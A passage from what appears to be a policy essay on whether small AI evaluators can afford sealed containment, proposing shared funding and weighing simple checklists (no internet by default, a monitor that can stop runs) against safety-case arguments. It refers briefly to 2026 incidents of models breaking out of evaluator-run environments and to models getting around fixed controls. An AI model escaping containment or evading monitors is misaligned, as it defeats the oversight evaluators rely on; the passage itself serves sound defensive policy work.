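That reply works less well for small evaluators, which are invited to work with the most capable models. A group of 20 people that runs Mythos 5 without safeguards can cause the same break-in as a company of 5,000. Several of the 2026 incidents happened in environments that someone other than the developer had built or run, and exempting small evaluators would leave a gap there.

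It would be better to help small evaluators pay for containment. A developer could cover the first-year cost of sealed containment for ten evaluators for about $3.9 million, at the middle estimate of $388,000 each. It loses roughly the same amount when a release is delayed by half a day. An evaluator that depends on a developer's money may be less willing to publish bad results, so a shared fund or a government grant would be safer than direct payment. Common standards can also save some money. Charnock and colleagues expect them to reduce the time companies and evaluators spend negotiating the terms of each test.

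Anthropic has moved away from fixed lists of controls, which it found "overly rigid", and now prefers that developers make a convincing argument that their systems are safe. This approach suits a fast-changing technology, but writing and defending such an argument takes specialists whom a small organisation may not have. A short checklist, such as no internet connection by default and a monitor that can stop the run, is cruder but much cheaper to follow. A few fixed requirements may therefore burden small evaluators less than a flexible standard, as long as someone updates the list when a new model can get around it.
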